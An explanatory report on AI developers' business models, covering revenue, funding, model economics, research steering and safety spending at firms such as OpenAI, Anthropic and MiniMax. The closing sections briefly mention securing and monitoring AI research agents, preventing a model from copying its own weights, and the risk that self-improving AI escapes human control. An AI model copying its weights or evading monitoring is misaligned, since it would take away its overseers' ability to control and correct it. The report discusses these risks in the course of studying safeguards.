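# How business models shape innovation and safety investment in AI developers

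## How AI developers earn, raise and spend money

An AI developer is a company that trains large AI models and offers them to others. Examples include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, which makes Gemini; and Chinese firms such as DeepSeek. A leading developer spends billions of dollars on computers and researchers before a new model earns anything, so it needs both customers and a source of money to cover its costs until they pay. A developer's business model is how it earns, raises and spends money, including the terms on which it releases its models.

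A developer's business model may affect more than its profit. A developer decides which abilities to build into its next model, whether outsiders may download it, and how much to spend on preventing accidents, misuse and theft. Each of these decisions has a financial cost. Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) argue in *Who Will Make Money on AI?* that experts on AI and national security have followed technical progress far more closely than companies' plans for making money, except for worrying that a race to release models tempts firms to cut corners.

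### The parts of a business model

A developer's revenue model is what it charges for and who pays. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) describes two main products. One is access through an API, a connection that lets a customer's software send text to a model and receive an answer. Developers usually price it per million tokens, which are units of text about as long as an English word. The other is a finished application, such as a chatbot, sold to people or firms by monthly or yearly subscription. Less commonly, developers license their models, as OpenAI does to Microsoft, which builds them into its own products. Some developers also sell advertising. The customer may be a business, a consumer, a government, or the developer itself, when it uses a model to improve another part of its business.

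A developer's funding structure is where its capital comes from and what it owes its funders in return. A venture investor wants its stake to grow in value, while a parent company may want the model to serve its existing products. Release terms determine who can have a copy of the model. A closed model stays on computers that its developer or a partner controls. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model (the numbers that determine its behaviour), run the model on their own machines and modify it.

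Two Chinese developers, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and MiniMax, both publish most of their models and sold shares to the public in Hong Kong a day apart in January 2026, but they have earned money in different ways. According to China Innovation Watch's *Zhipu and MiniMax burn $10 for every $1 in revenue* (2026), Z.ai took 85% of its revenue from installing models on business customers' own premises, while MiniMax took 71% from consumer apps. As Z.ai then moved to cloud services and API access, these installations fell from 73.7% of its revenue in 2025 to 13.5% in the first half of 2026, according to 张 in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, a Chinese-language summary of work by the research group Epoch AI.

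The move brought Z.ai closer to Anthropic's way of charging, though Anthropic keeps its models closed. Developers that release and sell their models in similar ways can still have different sources of funding. Like Z.ai, DeepSeek publishes its weights and sells API access, but its initial funding came from its founder's hedge fund, High-Flyer, as China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) reports.

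### The life of one model

Before a model's final training run, developers run small-scale experiments, generate artificial training data, test which ideas still work at larger scale, and train models they never release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final runs took about 10% of spending on research computing at OpenAI in 2024, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. The estimates have wide error bars, and MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its video models, but most of the money at all three developers went to the earlier work. A rival that learns from the leader which ideas work can therefore avoid much of this spending.

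Once a model is released, it brings in revenue, and the developer starts paying for inference (running the model for users). The best-documented case is GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship from August to December 2025. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates the finances of everything OpenAI sold in those four months, since nobody outside the company can separate one model's income from another's. It puts revenue at about $6bn and inference costs at about $4bn, with 40–50% of the inference serving people who paid nothing. Gross profit (revenue minus the direct cost of running the models) was therefore about $2bn, a margin of roughly 30%, compared with 60–80% for typical software. Staff, marketing and offices cost another $1.7bn, so OpenAI roughly broke even on running the service before paying Microsoft about a fifth of its revenue under an older agreement.

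OpenAI spent about $5bn on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's launch. At a gross profit of $2bn every four months, the model would have needed about ten months to earn that back, but OpenAI replaced it after four, in December. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months of its launch.

Open-weight models also limit what developers can charge. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that they trail closed models by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. Once an open model is good enough for a job, any company with the right hardware can sell access to it, and developers of closed models have to justify charging more. Customers have moved slowly so far. Among American businesses that buy AI and use the payments company Ramp, the share paying for platforms that serve open models rose from 4.5% in January 2026 to 6.1% in July (Fortune, 2026).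 But some prices are already falling. Anthropic put the effect of price cuts on new models and contractual discounts at about $600m between the second and third quarters of 2026. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) interprets this as a possible response to cheaper competitors.

Because a model's life is so short, delaying its release is expensive. If a rival's launch determines when a model loses its lead, an extra month of testing before release would cut a four-month life by a quarter and lose about $500m of gross profit, based on the GPT-5 estimates.

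### How a profitable model can lose a company money

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a worked example on the podcast Cheeky Pint. A company spends $100m on training a model in 2023. The model earns $200m in 2024, while the company spends $1bn on its successor. The successor earns $2bn in 2025, while the company spends $10bn on a third model. The first two models each earn twice what they cost, but the company loses $100m in 2023, $800m in 2024 and $8bn in 2025.

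Suppose each dollar spent developing a model brings back *r* dollars after inference costs, and each new model costs *g* times as much as the last. A company that spent *C* on its last model now receives *rC* and spends *gC* on the next, so its result for the year is (*r* − *g*)*C*. Each model pays for itself if *r* is above 1, but the company makes money that year only if *r* is above *g*. In Amodei's example, *r* is 2 and *g* is 10, so once the first model is on sale, losses grow tenfold with each new model even though every model earns the same return. The losses end when development costs stop multiplying, which Amodei expects to happen either because models can't get any larger or because they stop improving.

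Actual growth is slower than in the example. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that spending on computing grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. That spending includes inference, so these rates are only rough estimates of *g*.

Whether *r* is above 1 is less clear. The Decoder quoted Amodei as saying, "Every model is profitable, but the company is unprofitable every year," but the GPT-5 estimates imply an *r* of about 0.4. Sevilla and colleagues point out that research costs can't be cleanly assigned to one model. They counted only four months of research toward GPT-5, which makes the model look more profitable, but they counted all the research in those months, some of which will also help later models. For OpenAI in late 2025, their estimate still deserves more weight than Amodei's example, which he called cartoonish and which leaves out the cost of inference.

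Anthropic made an operating profit of $974m in the second quarter of 2026, its only profitable quarter in seven, but an operating loss of $567m in the third, even though revenue grew by 47%, to $17bn. In its amended S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, it blamed the loss mainly on $5bn of computing on short-term contracts, which cost far more than its long-term ones, and $2bn of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations (reported by Rijo, 2026, in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Its net loss for the first nine months was far larger, at $104bn, mostly because notes that investors can convert into shares rose in value, an increase that involved no spending by the company.

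### Who pays the developers and who funds them

Two revenue figures for the same company can differ widely and both be correct, because one may be earned revenue and the other run-rate revenue. Earned revenue is what a company took in over a stated period. Run-rate revenue scales a recent month or quarter up to a full year. OpenAI earned about $13bn during 2025 and ended the year with a run-rate above $20bn.

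Comparing revenue between companies requires even more care. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* warns that Anthropic's run-rate is not directly comparable with the revenue most software companies report, partly because of how it counts sales through Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek's revenue at about $1bn, while the research firm Rhodium Group estimates half that. Carpinelli and colleagues note that Google and Meta do not disclose what their AI research units earn.

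Most of the run-rates below are Epoch AI's figures for September 2026, as relayed by 张. Anthropic's is a newer estimate, for the end of October, from Sacra's *Anthropic*, which also gives the company's revenue split. OpenAI's earned revenue comes from an audited statement leaked to the press, which Cape Fear Advisors describes in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Epoch AI took earned revenue for Z.ai and MiniMax from documents they published before listing.

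| Developer | Main revenue sources | Run-rate revenue | Earned revenue | Main funders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Subscriptions, usage fees, some advertising | $40bn | $13.1bn (2025) | Microsoft, private investors |
| Anthropic | Usage fees (79%), subscriptions (21%) | $80bn | $33.2bn (Jan–Sept 2026) | Private investors, Google, Amazon |
| Google | Advertising, cloud services, subscriptions | Not disclosed for AI alone | Not disclosed for AI alone | Its parent, Alphabet |
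| Meta | Advertising in its own apps | Not disclosed for AI alone | Not disclosed for AI alone | Its own advertising income, borrowing |
| xAI | Subscriptions and usage fees for its model Grok | – | – | Its owner, SpaceX |
| Mistral | Usage fees, subscriptions | – | – | Private investors |
| DeepSeek | Usage fees | $0.5bn–1bn | – | High-Flyer; share sale planned |
| Z.ai | Usage fees and cloud services; private installations until 2025 | $1.8bn | $27m (Jan–June 2025) | Public shareholders |
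| MiniMax | Consumer apps, usage fees, advertising | $0.8bn | $53m (Jan–Sept 2025) | Public shareholders |

Funders are often also suppliers or rivals. Nearly half of OpenAI's $34bn of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, one of its largest investors. Google invests in Anthropic, rents computers to it and competes with it. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25bn a month to use a data centre in Memphis, according to Your AI Reference (2026), citing CNBC's reading of SpaceX's prospectus. SpaceX owns xAI, so it benefits financially from the success of one of xAI's competitors.

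Fundraising has also grown quickly. OpenAI raised $122bn in a single round in early 2026, and Anthropic raised $65bn in May. In China, Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, together raised about 9bn yuan from private investors in 2025. In the first eight months of 2026, they raised 179bn yuan (about $27bn) from private investors and share sales, according to Rhodium figures reported in 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). State funds and related institutions supplied about a quarter of that year's direct investment in Chinese AI.

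### Where the money goes

Epoch AI has broken down spending at the three developers for which it found enough data. The percentages are shares of total operating expenses, including stock-based pay.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, Jan–Sept 2025 | Z.ai, Jan–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7bn | $314m | $312m |
| Computing for research and training | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Computing for inference | 28% | 12% | 3% |
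| Staff | 30%, together with other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | Counted with staff | 27% | 15% |

The Chinese figures come from listing documents. The Anthropic figures rest on projections that reached the press in December 2025. Only the revenue figure is easy to check, and it was close to the actual result. Epoch AI assumed $4.5bn for the year, and Anthropic later reported $4.6bn. For the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic reported total costs of $34.5bn, of which $18.8bn, a little over half, was for computing and infrastructure. Epoch AI put that share at 70% for 2025, though the categories may not match exactly.

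None of the three breakdowns lists safety spending separately. Staff costs include safety researchers' salaries, and research costs probably include the computing that testers use.

The three companies differ most in their spending on inference. Part of the gap reflects scale, since Anthropic had far more sales relative to its research spending. Dividing inference costs by revenue removes that effect, but a gap remains. Z.ai spent about 33 cents on inference per dollar of revenue, Anthropic 60 and MiniMax 72. A simple explanation is that they earned revenue in different ways. Z.ai sold installations that ran on customers' own machines, Anthropic sold tokens from computers it rented, and MiniMax ran consumer apps in which only about 6% of users paid.

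### What would show that a business model made the difference

A developer's costs can be calculated almost directly from its revenue model, but its decisions about research and safety cannot. To tell whether the source of its money caused those decisions, we have to ask whether the same developer, with the same AI model, founders and chips, would have acted differently if its money had come from somewhere else.

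Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI cannot isolate the effect of their business models. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, and Amodei argues that business customers reward smarter models more than consumers do. But a developer with a better product can charge more and afford more research and safety work, whoever its customers are. Founders' beliefs are even harder to separate from the business model, because they can shape both the choice of customers and the safety budget. Amodei told Cheeky Pint that Anthropic probably works on science and medicine "out of proportion to its immediate profitability". If that is right, belief outweighed income in that decision. The companies also differ in access to computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had much less than OpenAI in 2025, and a shortage of chips is itself a reason to prefer customers who pay more per token.

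Better evidence would come from a developer whose source of income changed while everything else stayed the same. The income would have to change before the behaviour did, preferably because of an outside event such as a new law or a lost contract, since a company that already planned to change its research might choose new customers to suit. A similar developer that kept its old source of income should show no such change in behaviour. Z.ai's move away from private installations in 2026 would be hard to use as a test, because the company also gained public shareholders that January and its run-rate rose about twentyfold by August. Any change in its safety spending over those months would have at least three possible causes.

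Comparing businesses within one company rules out some explanations, such as differences in founders and funders. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax had a gross margin of 4.7% on its consumer apps and 69.4% on its platform and business services, according to 张. The type of product could still explain the gap, since video is expensive to generate. The small number of developers also makes it hard to draw conclusions. Denain and Wu found that MiniMax put a larger share of its research computing into final training runs than Z.ai did. They suggested that the two companies' business models might help explain the difference, but declined to conclude anything from three companies.

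Where no clean comparison exists, internal records can help, such as a budget request that managers refused because of lost sales or a contract in which a customer demanded a safeguard. Executives' public explanations are weaker evidence because executives have investors to reassure. A formal model can show that an incentive would produce a result under stated assumptions, but not that it did. If a developer's safety budget held steady while its customers and funders changed, or if two developers with the same kinds of customers and funders kept very different safety budgets for years, something other than the business model would have to explain those budgets.

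## Whether revenue models steer innovation

The argument that revenue models steer innovation has two premises. The first is that customers differ in what they pay for. A software company will pay for working code, while someone chatting on a phone may pay nothing. The second is that developers direct their research to where they expect it to make money. It seems to follow that developers with different customers will invent different things.

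The conclusion also assumes that a developer finds it harder to change its revenue model than its research. If it can find new customers or set new prices within a few months, it can invent something first and then look for buyers, so the invention will shape the revenue model.

### Why research might follow the money

Economists call the general idea directed technical change. Daron Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* (2002) models inventors who choose between improving tools for one group of users and for another. The value of an invention for group 1 divided by the value of one for group 2 is (*p*₁/*p*₂)^(1/*β*) × *N*₁/*N*₂, where *p* is the price of what each group produces, *N* is the size of the group, and *β* is a constant between 0 and 1. Inventors therefore favour large groups and groups whose output is expensive. Suppose programmers' output sells for five times the price of casual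 users' output, there are a tenth as many programmers, and *β* is a half. An invention for programmers is then worth 25 × 0.1, or 2.5, times as much as one for casual users.

Drug research provides good evidence for the effect. In *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), Acemoglu and Joshua Linn used the ageing of the American population to measure it, because ageing changed the number of likely buyers for each type of drug regardless of what drug companies did. They estimated that a 1% larger potential market brought 4–6% more new drugs. Nobody has run a comparable test on AI developers, whose markets are only a few years old.

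Older work is about which firms have the most reason to invent at all. Joseph Schumpeter argued in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that large firms with market power can pay for research out of profits and keep the gains. Kenneth Arrow (1962) identified a way that market power can weaken the incentive to invent. A monopolist that earns π₀ now and would earn π₁ after an invention gains only π₁ − π₀, because the new product replaces its own sales, while a newcomer with no sales to lose gains all of π₁.

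Arrow's point applies to a company that charges by the token. Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). Customers would then have to buy two-thirds more tasks for Anthropic's revenue to recover, though its profit may recover sooner if the tasks also cost less to run. A monopolist might have kept selling the more expensive model instead. Anthropic had little existing income to protect, because rivals would have taken those customers anyway. Competition can therefore push a developer towards inventions that its revenue model alone would discourage.

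### Coding at Anthropic

About 11,900 Anthropic customers have passed $100,000 in spending, while business users of Claude who don't write code average less than $75 a month, according to Rijo. In 2025 Anthropic billed about 83% of its revenue by usage, according to a summary of the S-1 by the Chinese outlet Huxiu. Usage billing rewards a developer for models that can work longer without help. A coding agent (a program that plans, writes and tests software by itself) uses tokens the whole time it works, so an agent that works for three hours brings in more revenue per job than one that fails after ten minutes. Under a fixed subscription, the extra work would add to the developer's costs but not its revenue.

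Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025. In January 2026 it released Claude Cowork, which does office work such as reading files and operating other applications, and in September it began merging Cowork with its ordinary chat product. So Anthropic extended its agents to the users who were paying it least. This still fits Acemoglu's model, in which inventors respond to expected profit, but it means a developer's current revenue is a poor predictor of its next research project.

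Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and xAI largely to its early focus on business customers. Those customers wanted code, but Anthropic does not seem to have started Claude Code to meet that demand. The tool reportedly began as an experiment by one engineer, Boris Cherny, who told the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer in 2025 that he had built a prototype for his own use and that it spread among colleagues before anyone sold it.

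Coding also suits the way developers train models. A computer can run a program and check whether it works, so a developer can give a model millions of exercises and reward the correct answers without paying anyone to mark them. A computer can't check a legal strategy or a marketing plan this way. Models would probably have improved quickly at coding even if programmers had paid no more than other customers.

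### Why OpenAI dropped Sora

OpenAI's withdrawal of Sora, its video generator, allows a closer look at a decision about money, because the company's founders and chief executive did not change. OpenAI previewed the first version in February 2024 and released Sora 2, with its own app, in September 2025. *Sora 2 is here* (2025) presented video as a step towards AI systems that understand the physical world.

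The app reached about a million daily users and then lost more than half of them. Most of its income came from ChatGPT subscribers who paid $20 or $200 a month, according to DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. Invited users could also make about five short videos a day for free. Within a plan's limits, each extra video cost OpenAI money without adding revenue.

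The Journal put Sora's losses at about $1m a day. Sacra's *Why Sora failed* puts spending on video generation alone at $15m a day, at about $1.30 per ten-second clip. At that price, $15m would pay for 11.5 million clips, or more than eleven a day for every user at the app's peak. The Journal's figure fits better with an app that had half a million daily users by the end.

A loss of $1m a day on Sora comes to $365m a year, less than 3% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, so the company could have kept paying it. Computing power was harder to spare. Before announcing Sora's closure in March 2026, OpenAI had reportedly moved its processors to a new model for coding and business products. It also turned down the Sora team's proposal to train another video model for use inside ChatGPT. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI cuts Sora with $1M-a-day costs to free up resources* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that focusing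 on where it applied computing would help it deliver "more efficiently to enterprises and developers". OpenAI also gave up a partnership in which Disney had agreed to license its characters for Sora and take a $1bn stake in the company, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reports.

This is good evidence that OpenAI sends computing power where it expects to earn most, but weaker evidence about the direction of its research. OpenAI gave the processors to paying customers but moved the Sora team to a long-term project, simulating the physical world for robotics. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* also mentions other motives, including copyright trouble, fear that low-quality videos would harm OpenAI's brand and, above all, pressure from Anthropic. Sora 2 Pro had also fallen to 19th place on a leaderboard of video models.

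Other companies carried on with video. The Chinese firm Kuaishou increased revenue from its video model Kling and is preparing to list it in Hong Kong, according to TecStudio's *OpenAI encerra Sora enquanto Kling avança em plano de IPO* (2026). MiniMax took 32.7% of its 2025 revenue from its Hailuo video models. Kuaishou runs a short-video platform, so it already had the footage and an audience, whereas OpenAI had a more profitable use for its chips. The steering argument helps explain why the same technology was worth keeping at one company and not at the other, since their alternatives differed. The effect may not have lasted, though. By October 2026 OpenAI was planning to bring Sora back, judging by the headline of The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*.

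Denain and Wu estimate that one Hailuo model took about 40% of MiniMax's spending on final training runs in 2025, but this isn't independent evidence that spending follows revenue. They judged the estimate reasonable partly because spending on a model tends to match its commercial importance. The estimate is also very uncertain ($5m to $51m).

### Surprises and a developer without customers

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free research preview with no revenue model. Staff later told MIT Technology Review that its popularity had surprised them. OpenAI announced a paid subscription about two months after the release. In this case the capability led to the revenue model, and Claude Code may be another example.

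These surprises count against the idea that managers commission inventions to suit their customers. They count less against the weaker idea that revenue may have little influence on what engineers try but a large influence on which projects survive. Engineers try many things, often for their own reasons, and managers then decide which of them get staff and computing power. Claude Code survived and grew into a family of products, while Sora, for at least six months, did not.

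DeepSeek began with almost no need for customers because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, could draw on the money and large stock of AI chips of his hedge fund, High-Flyer. DeepSeek put much of its effort into efficiency. The technical report on its V2 model (2024) describes a design that needs 93% less working memory to keep track of a long text than the company's earlier model. DeepSeek published the method and the weights, which let other companies build on both.

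A company that must sell tokens next quarter might not have done that. But Liang told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that money had never been the problem for DeepSeek, and that the problem was access to advanced chips, which American export controls restricted. A developer short of chips has good reason to save memory, however it is funded. DeepSeek also ended up with much the same products as other developers: a chatbot, a coding model and a reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before it answers). Its planned share sale will bring in outside shareholders for the first time. Comparing its research before and after the sale would be a better test of whether funding steers innovation than anything in its record so far, provided its supply of chips doesn't change at the same time.

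### Whether followers need less experimentation

Techniques also spread between companies too quickly for any one revenue model to have a lasting effect on innovation. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model in September 2024, and DeepSeek published a comparable one, along with its method, four months later. OpenAI and Google released coding agents for the command line within about four months of Claude Code's preview, although at the time OpenAI earned most of its revenue from consumer subscriptions and Google from advertising.

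Denain and Wu list several ways innovations spread between AI developers. Researchers publish papers and pass on rumours. Companies study how a rival's model behaves, or train their own on its answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Sometimes knowing that an advance is possible is enough for a rival to reproduce it.

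If followers can learn what works from the leaders, they should run fewer experiments, and a larger share of their research computing should go into the final training runs of the models they release. Denain and Wu tested this prediction on OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. For the two Chinese companies, they took research spending from the listing documents. They estimated the cost of the final runs from the number of calculations each run needed, the speed of the chips, the share of that speed developers achieve in practice, and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip per hour. They matched each period's spending with models released a quarter later, because developers spend the money before they release the model.

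MiniMax's share was about twice OpenAI's, as predicted, but Z.ai's was not clearly different from OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Excluding MiniMax's video models removes most of its gap with OpenAI, but this overcorrects because it subtracts video from the final runs and not from the research total.

The share may also be the wrong measure. A follower that trains smaller models spends less on both final runs and experiments, so the ratio can stay the same while spending on exploration falls sharply. Based on Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI spent about $4.5bn in 2024 on research computing other than final runs. Z.ai spent about $190m over a year and MiniMax about $110m, which is 24 and 41 times less. The gap suggests that followers get by with far less exploration in absolute terms, but it doesn't prove that they copied, because their models were weaker than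 OpenAI's best and later experiments are cheaper for everyone.

If ideas spread between developers, a developer's own revenue model is a poor predictor of what it will build. But the revenue of whichever company pays for the exploration could still steer the whole field, because the others take up the directions it found worth pursuing.

### Selling tokens and the alternatives

The argument so far assumes that developers sell access to their models. In *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (October 2026), the economist Andrew Peterson asked whether selling access could ever justify what investors have paid for OpenAI and Anthropic, and what else the two companies might sell.

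Peterson's baseline covers subscriptions, seats that businesses buy for their staff, and usage fees. It excludes advertising, installation work, payment by results, licences, royalties, and profits from companies a developer holds a stake in. The targets are the valuations from two funding rounds, $852bn for OpenAI in March 2026 and $965bn for Anthropic in May. At the time, OpenAI was taking in about $2bn a month, and Anthropic had a revenue run-rate above $47bn.

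Peterson starts from a company's price and solves for the revenue it would need in year ten. This reverses a standard valuation, in which an analyst forecasts a company's cash flows, discounts them (a dollar next year counts for less than a dollar today) and adds them up to get a price. The main case assumes that investors want a 15% annual return, that the share of revenue left as cash after all costs rises steadily from −10% to 25%, and that growth after year ten is 2%.

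OpenAI then needs $1.32tn of revenue in year ten, of which about $330bn would be free cash. If that cash grows by 2% a year forever, the cash from later years is worth 330 × 1.02 ÷ (0.15 − 0.02), or about $2.6tn, in year ten. Discounted at 15% a year for ten years, that is about $640bn today, so three-quarters of OpenAI's price depends on cash it would earn after 2036.

| Assumptions | OpenAI, revenue needed in year ten | Anthropic, revenue needed in year ten |
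|---|---|---|
| 15% return, 25% cash margin | $1,321bn | $1,469bn |
| 15% return, 40% cash margin | $797bn | $879bn |
| 10% return, 25% cash margin | $571bn | $638bn |
| 10% return, 40% cash margin | $347bn | $386bn |

The main case requires revenue to grow 49% a year for a decade at OpenAI and 41% at Anthropic. The most favourable case requires 31% and 23%. Anthropic has grown quickly since Peterson's starting date, and from its October run-rate of about $80bn the main case would require about 34% a year. But doubling the starting revenue lowers the revenue needed in year ten by only 2–3%, and the prices under discussion have risen too. At $1.43tn for OpenAI and $2tn for Anthropic, the two companies would together need year-ten revenue of $5.4tn in the main case or $1.4tn in the most favourable one.

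Peterson compares these sums with what customers might spend. If people and businesses spent $5tn on AI software and services in 2036, an illustrative figure, OpenAI and Anthropic would need 56% of it in the main case and 15% in the favourable one, at the original prices. If customers spent only $2tn, the two companies would need more than all of it in the main case.

If OpenAI had 200 million paying consumers and 100 million business seats, up from about 50 million and 9 million in February 2026, subscriptions would bring in $52.8bn a year at Peterson's benchmark prices. Usage fees would have to supply another $295bn even in the favourable case. A developer with that target has a strong reason to work on agents that do large amounts of paid work, and much less reason to improve casual conversation.

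Usage fees also carry a risk for the seller, because some technical improvements reduce what customers spend, such as tools that reuse earlier computation or send easy questions to cheaper models. Customers of the cloud platform Vercel used nearly twice as many OpenAI tokens in July 2026 as in June, but the tokens' total value at published prices grew by only about 15%.

### Evidence of other plans

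Peterson collected 61 public documents, including company announcements, investors' statements and press reports, and found that the two companies do plan to earn money in other ways, though few of the financial terms are public.

| Source of income | What the companies have done | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Licences and payment by result | OpenAI's finance chief proposed both for scientific work in January 2026 | Any signed terms |
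| Stakes in other businesses | OpenAI took a stake in Thrive Holdings, which owns accounting and IT service firms | The size of the stake |
| Installing AI for customers | OpenAI controls a new deployment company; Anthropic reportedly committed about $300m to a similar venture | What either will earn after paying outside investors |
| Products from joint research | Ginkgo Bioworks sells a laboratory mix based on experiments that GPT-5 proposed | Whether OpenAI gets a share |
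| Research inside the company | Anthropic bought the biotechnology start-up Coefficient Bio | Whether any drug candidate exists |

Ginkgo's product shows why the form of payment could affect research. GPT-5 proposed experiments, Ginkgo's automated laboratory ran them, and the partners reported a 40% cut in the cost of producing one protein. If OpenAI earns only usage fees, it receives the same amount for a useless experiment as for a valuable one. With a royalty, it would earn more from the valuable one and would have a reason to train biology models even if customers might never buy many tokens from them. Economists use the term "value capture" for the share of the gains that a seller can turn into income. Peterson, following the economist David Teece, says that much of the gain may go to whoever owns the laboratories, factories or sales networks that an invention needs.

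Customers can also leave once AI becomes central to their product. The robotics company Figure dropped OpenAI's models in 2025 and built its own because it needed a model it could keep adapting to its robots. Ginkgo could use an outside model because the task had clear boundaries, with the model proposing an experiment and the laboratory running it.

None of this proves that either company has changed its research to suit a new source of income. The arrangements are small compared with the valuations. Accenture, one of the world's largest consulting firms, produced $10.9bn of free cash flow in its 2025 financial year, about 3% of what either developer would need each year in Peterson's main case. Peterson also can't tell what the investors believed. They may have expected royalties or very fast growth in usage fees, or they may have paid too much.

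### Automating AI research

A developer can also profit from using its own models. If they can do AI research, they may produce better models sooner and at lower cost, and the developer earns its return through later sales. OpenAI has named an automated AI researcher as a business goal. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic's core plan is "closing the loop", meaning that AI systems build their own successors, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

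Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how people at the company wrote the code until 2023, then copied short pieces from chatbots, later let agents edit whole files, and now use agents that run code and hand hours of work to other agents. Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the preview of Claude Code, according to DeepLearning.AI's *RSI Is the New AGI*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for closing the loop.) The share of code is an imperfect measure, since choosing which experiments to run may be a bigger obstacle than writing their code. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, puts the chance that an AI model fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 above 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

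Such a plan changes which inventions are worth making. A coding model that made OpenAI's research 10% more productive in the four months before GPT-5's launch would have been worth about $500m even without paying customers, because that research cost about $5bn. That is a quarter of the gross profit OpenAI made from all its customers in the next four months. As research budgets grow, the developer's own needs matter more relative to those of its customers. This favours coding, experiment design and long unsupervised work over, say, video or companionship.

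The effect can also build on itself. In Acemoglu's model, progress in one direction can make further progress in that direction easier, so an early lead persists. AI that speeds up AI research is an extreme case, because developers can also use the product to build the next one.

For now it is hard to say whether customer demand or internal use steers innovation, because both give developers a reason to build coding agents. Programmers pay well for these agents, which also speed up research. The two influences would diverge if a developer withheld its best model from customers for its own use, or took computing power away from paying users to run more experiments. Belief may also steer innovation, since people who expect AI to build its own successors may work towards that whatever their customers want.

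The plan is still limited by income, because, as Peterson points out, faster research pays only if customers buy the results, costs stay under control and rivals don't catch up immediately. A research agent used only inside the company also has no outside buyer who could insist on safeguards. Anthropic warns that full self-improvement might raise the risk that people lose control of AI, and that securing and monitoring these systems would then matter much more. The developer would have to pay for that work without any customer asking for it.

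## What counts as safety investment and how much there is

Developers describe several things as investing in safety, including research, filters, tests, decisions not to sell a model, and securing and monitoring AI research agents. Some of this would make business sense even to a company that cared only about profit, so how much a developer spends on safety can depend heavily on whether the definition includes such work.

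### What developers pay for

| Activity | What it involves | Where the cost falls |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Finding ways to train models that pursue the goals their developers intended | Researchers, research computing |
| Safeguards against misuse | Filters that block dangerous requests, such as help with a bioweapon | Extra computing on each request, annoyed customers |
| Evaluations | Testing what a model can do and how it tends to behave | Testers, computing, time before release |
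| Monitoring | Watching how customers and the developer's own AI agents behave | Computing, investigators |
| Security of model weights | Preventing thieves, staff or the model itself from copying its parameters | Engineers, hardware, slower work for staff |
| Delaying or withholding a model | Leaving time for the other work, or keeping a dangerous model off the market | Lost revenue, perhaps a lost lead |

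The categories overlap. Anthropic, for instance, runs bug bounty programmes, which reward outsiders for finding flaws in both its misuse filters and its security.

Developers' published safety policies are little help in estimating what their safety work costs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most developers wrote that they "may consider" important steps or would take them "as appropriate", and they tended to promise to develop safeguards without specifying them. A policy may also cover only part of a company's safety work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, for example, covers catastrophic risks, while the company addresses other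 harms through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

Other organisations bear some of the cost of safety work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked with Anthropic's internal data for about eleven weeks in 2026. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment from developers, although they give it access to their models and tokens to run them. Its donors therefore pay for work that a developer would otherwise have to fund from its safety budget.

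Delaying a release can cost more than everything else in the table (an estimated $500m a month in the case of GPT-5), but company accounts don't record lost sales. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. Putting a figure on that would require estimating what customers would have bought.

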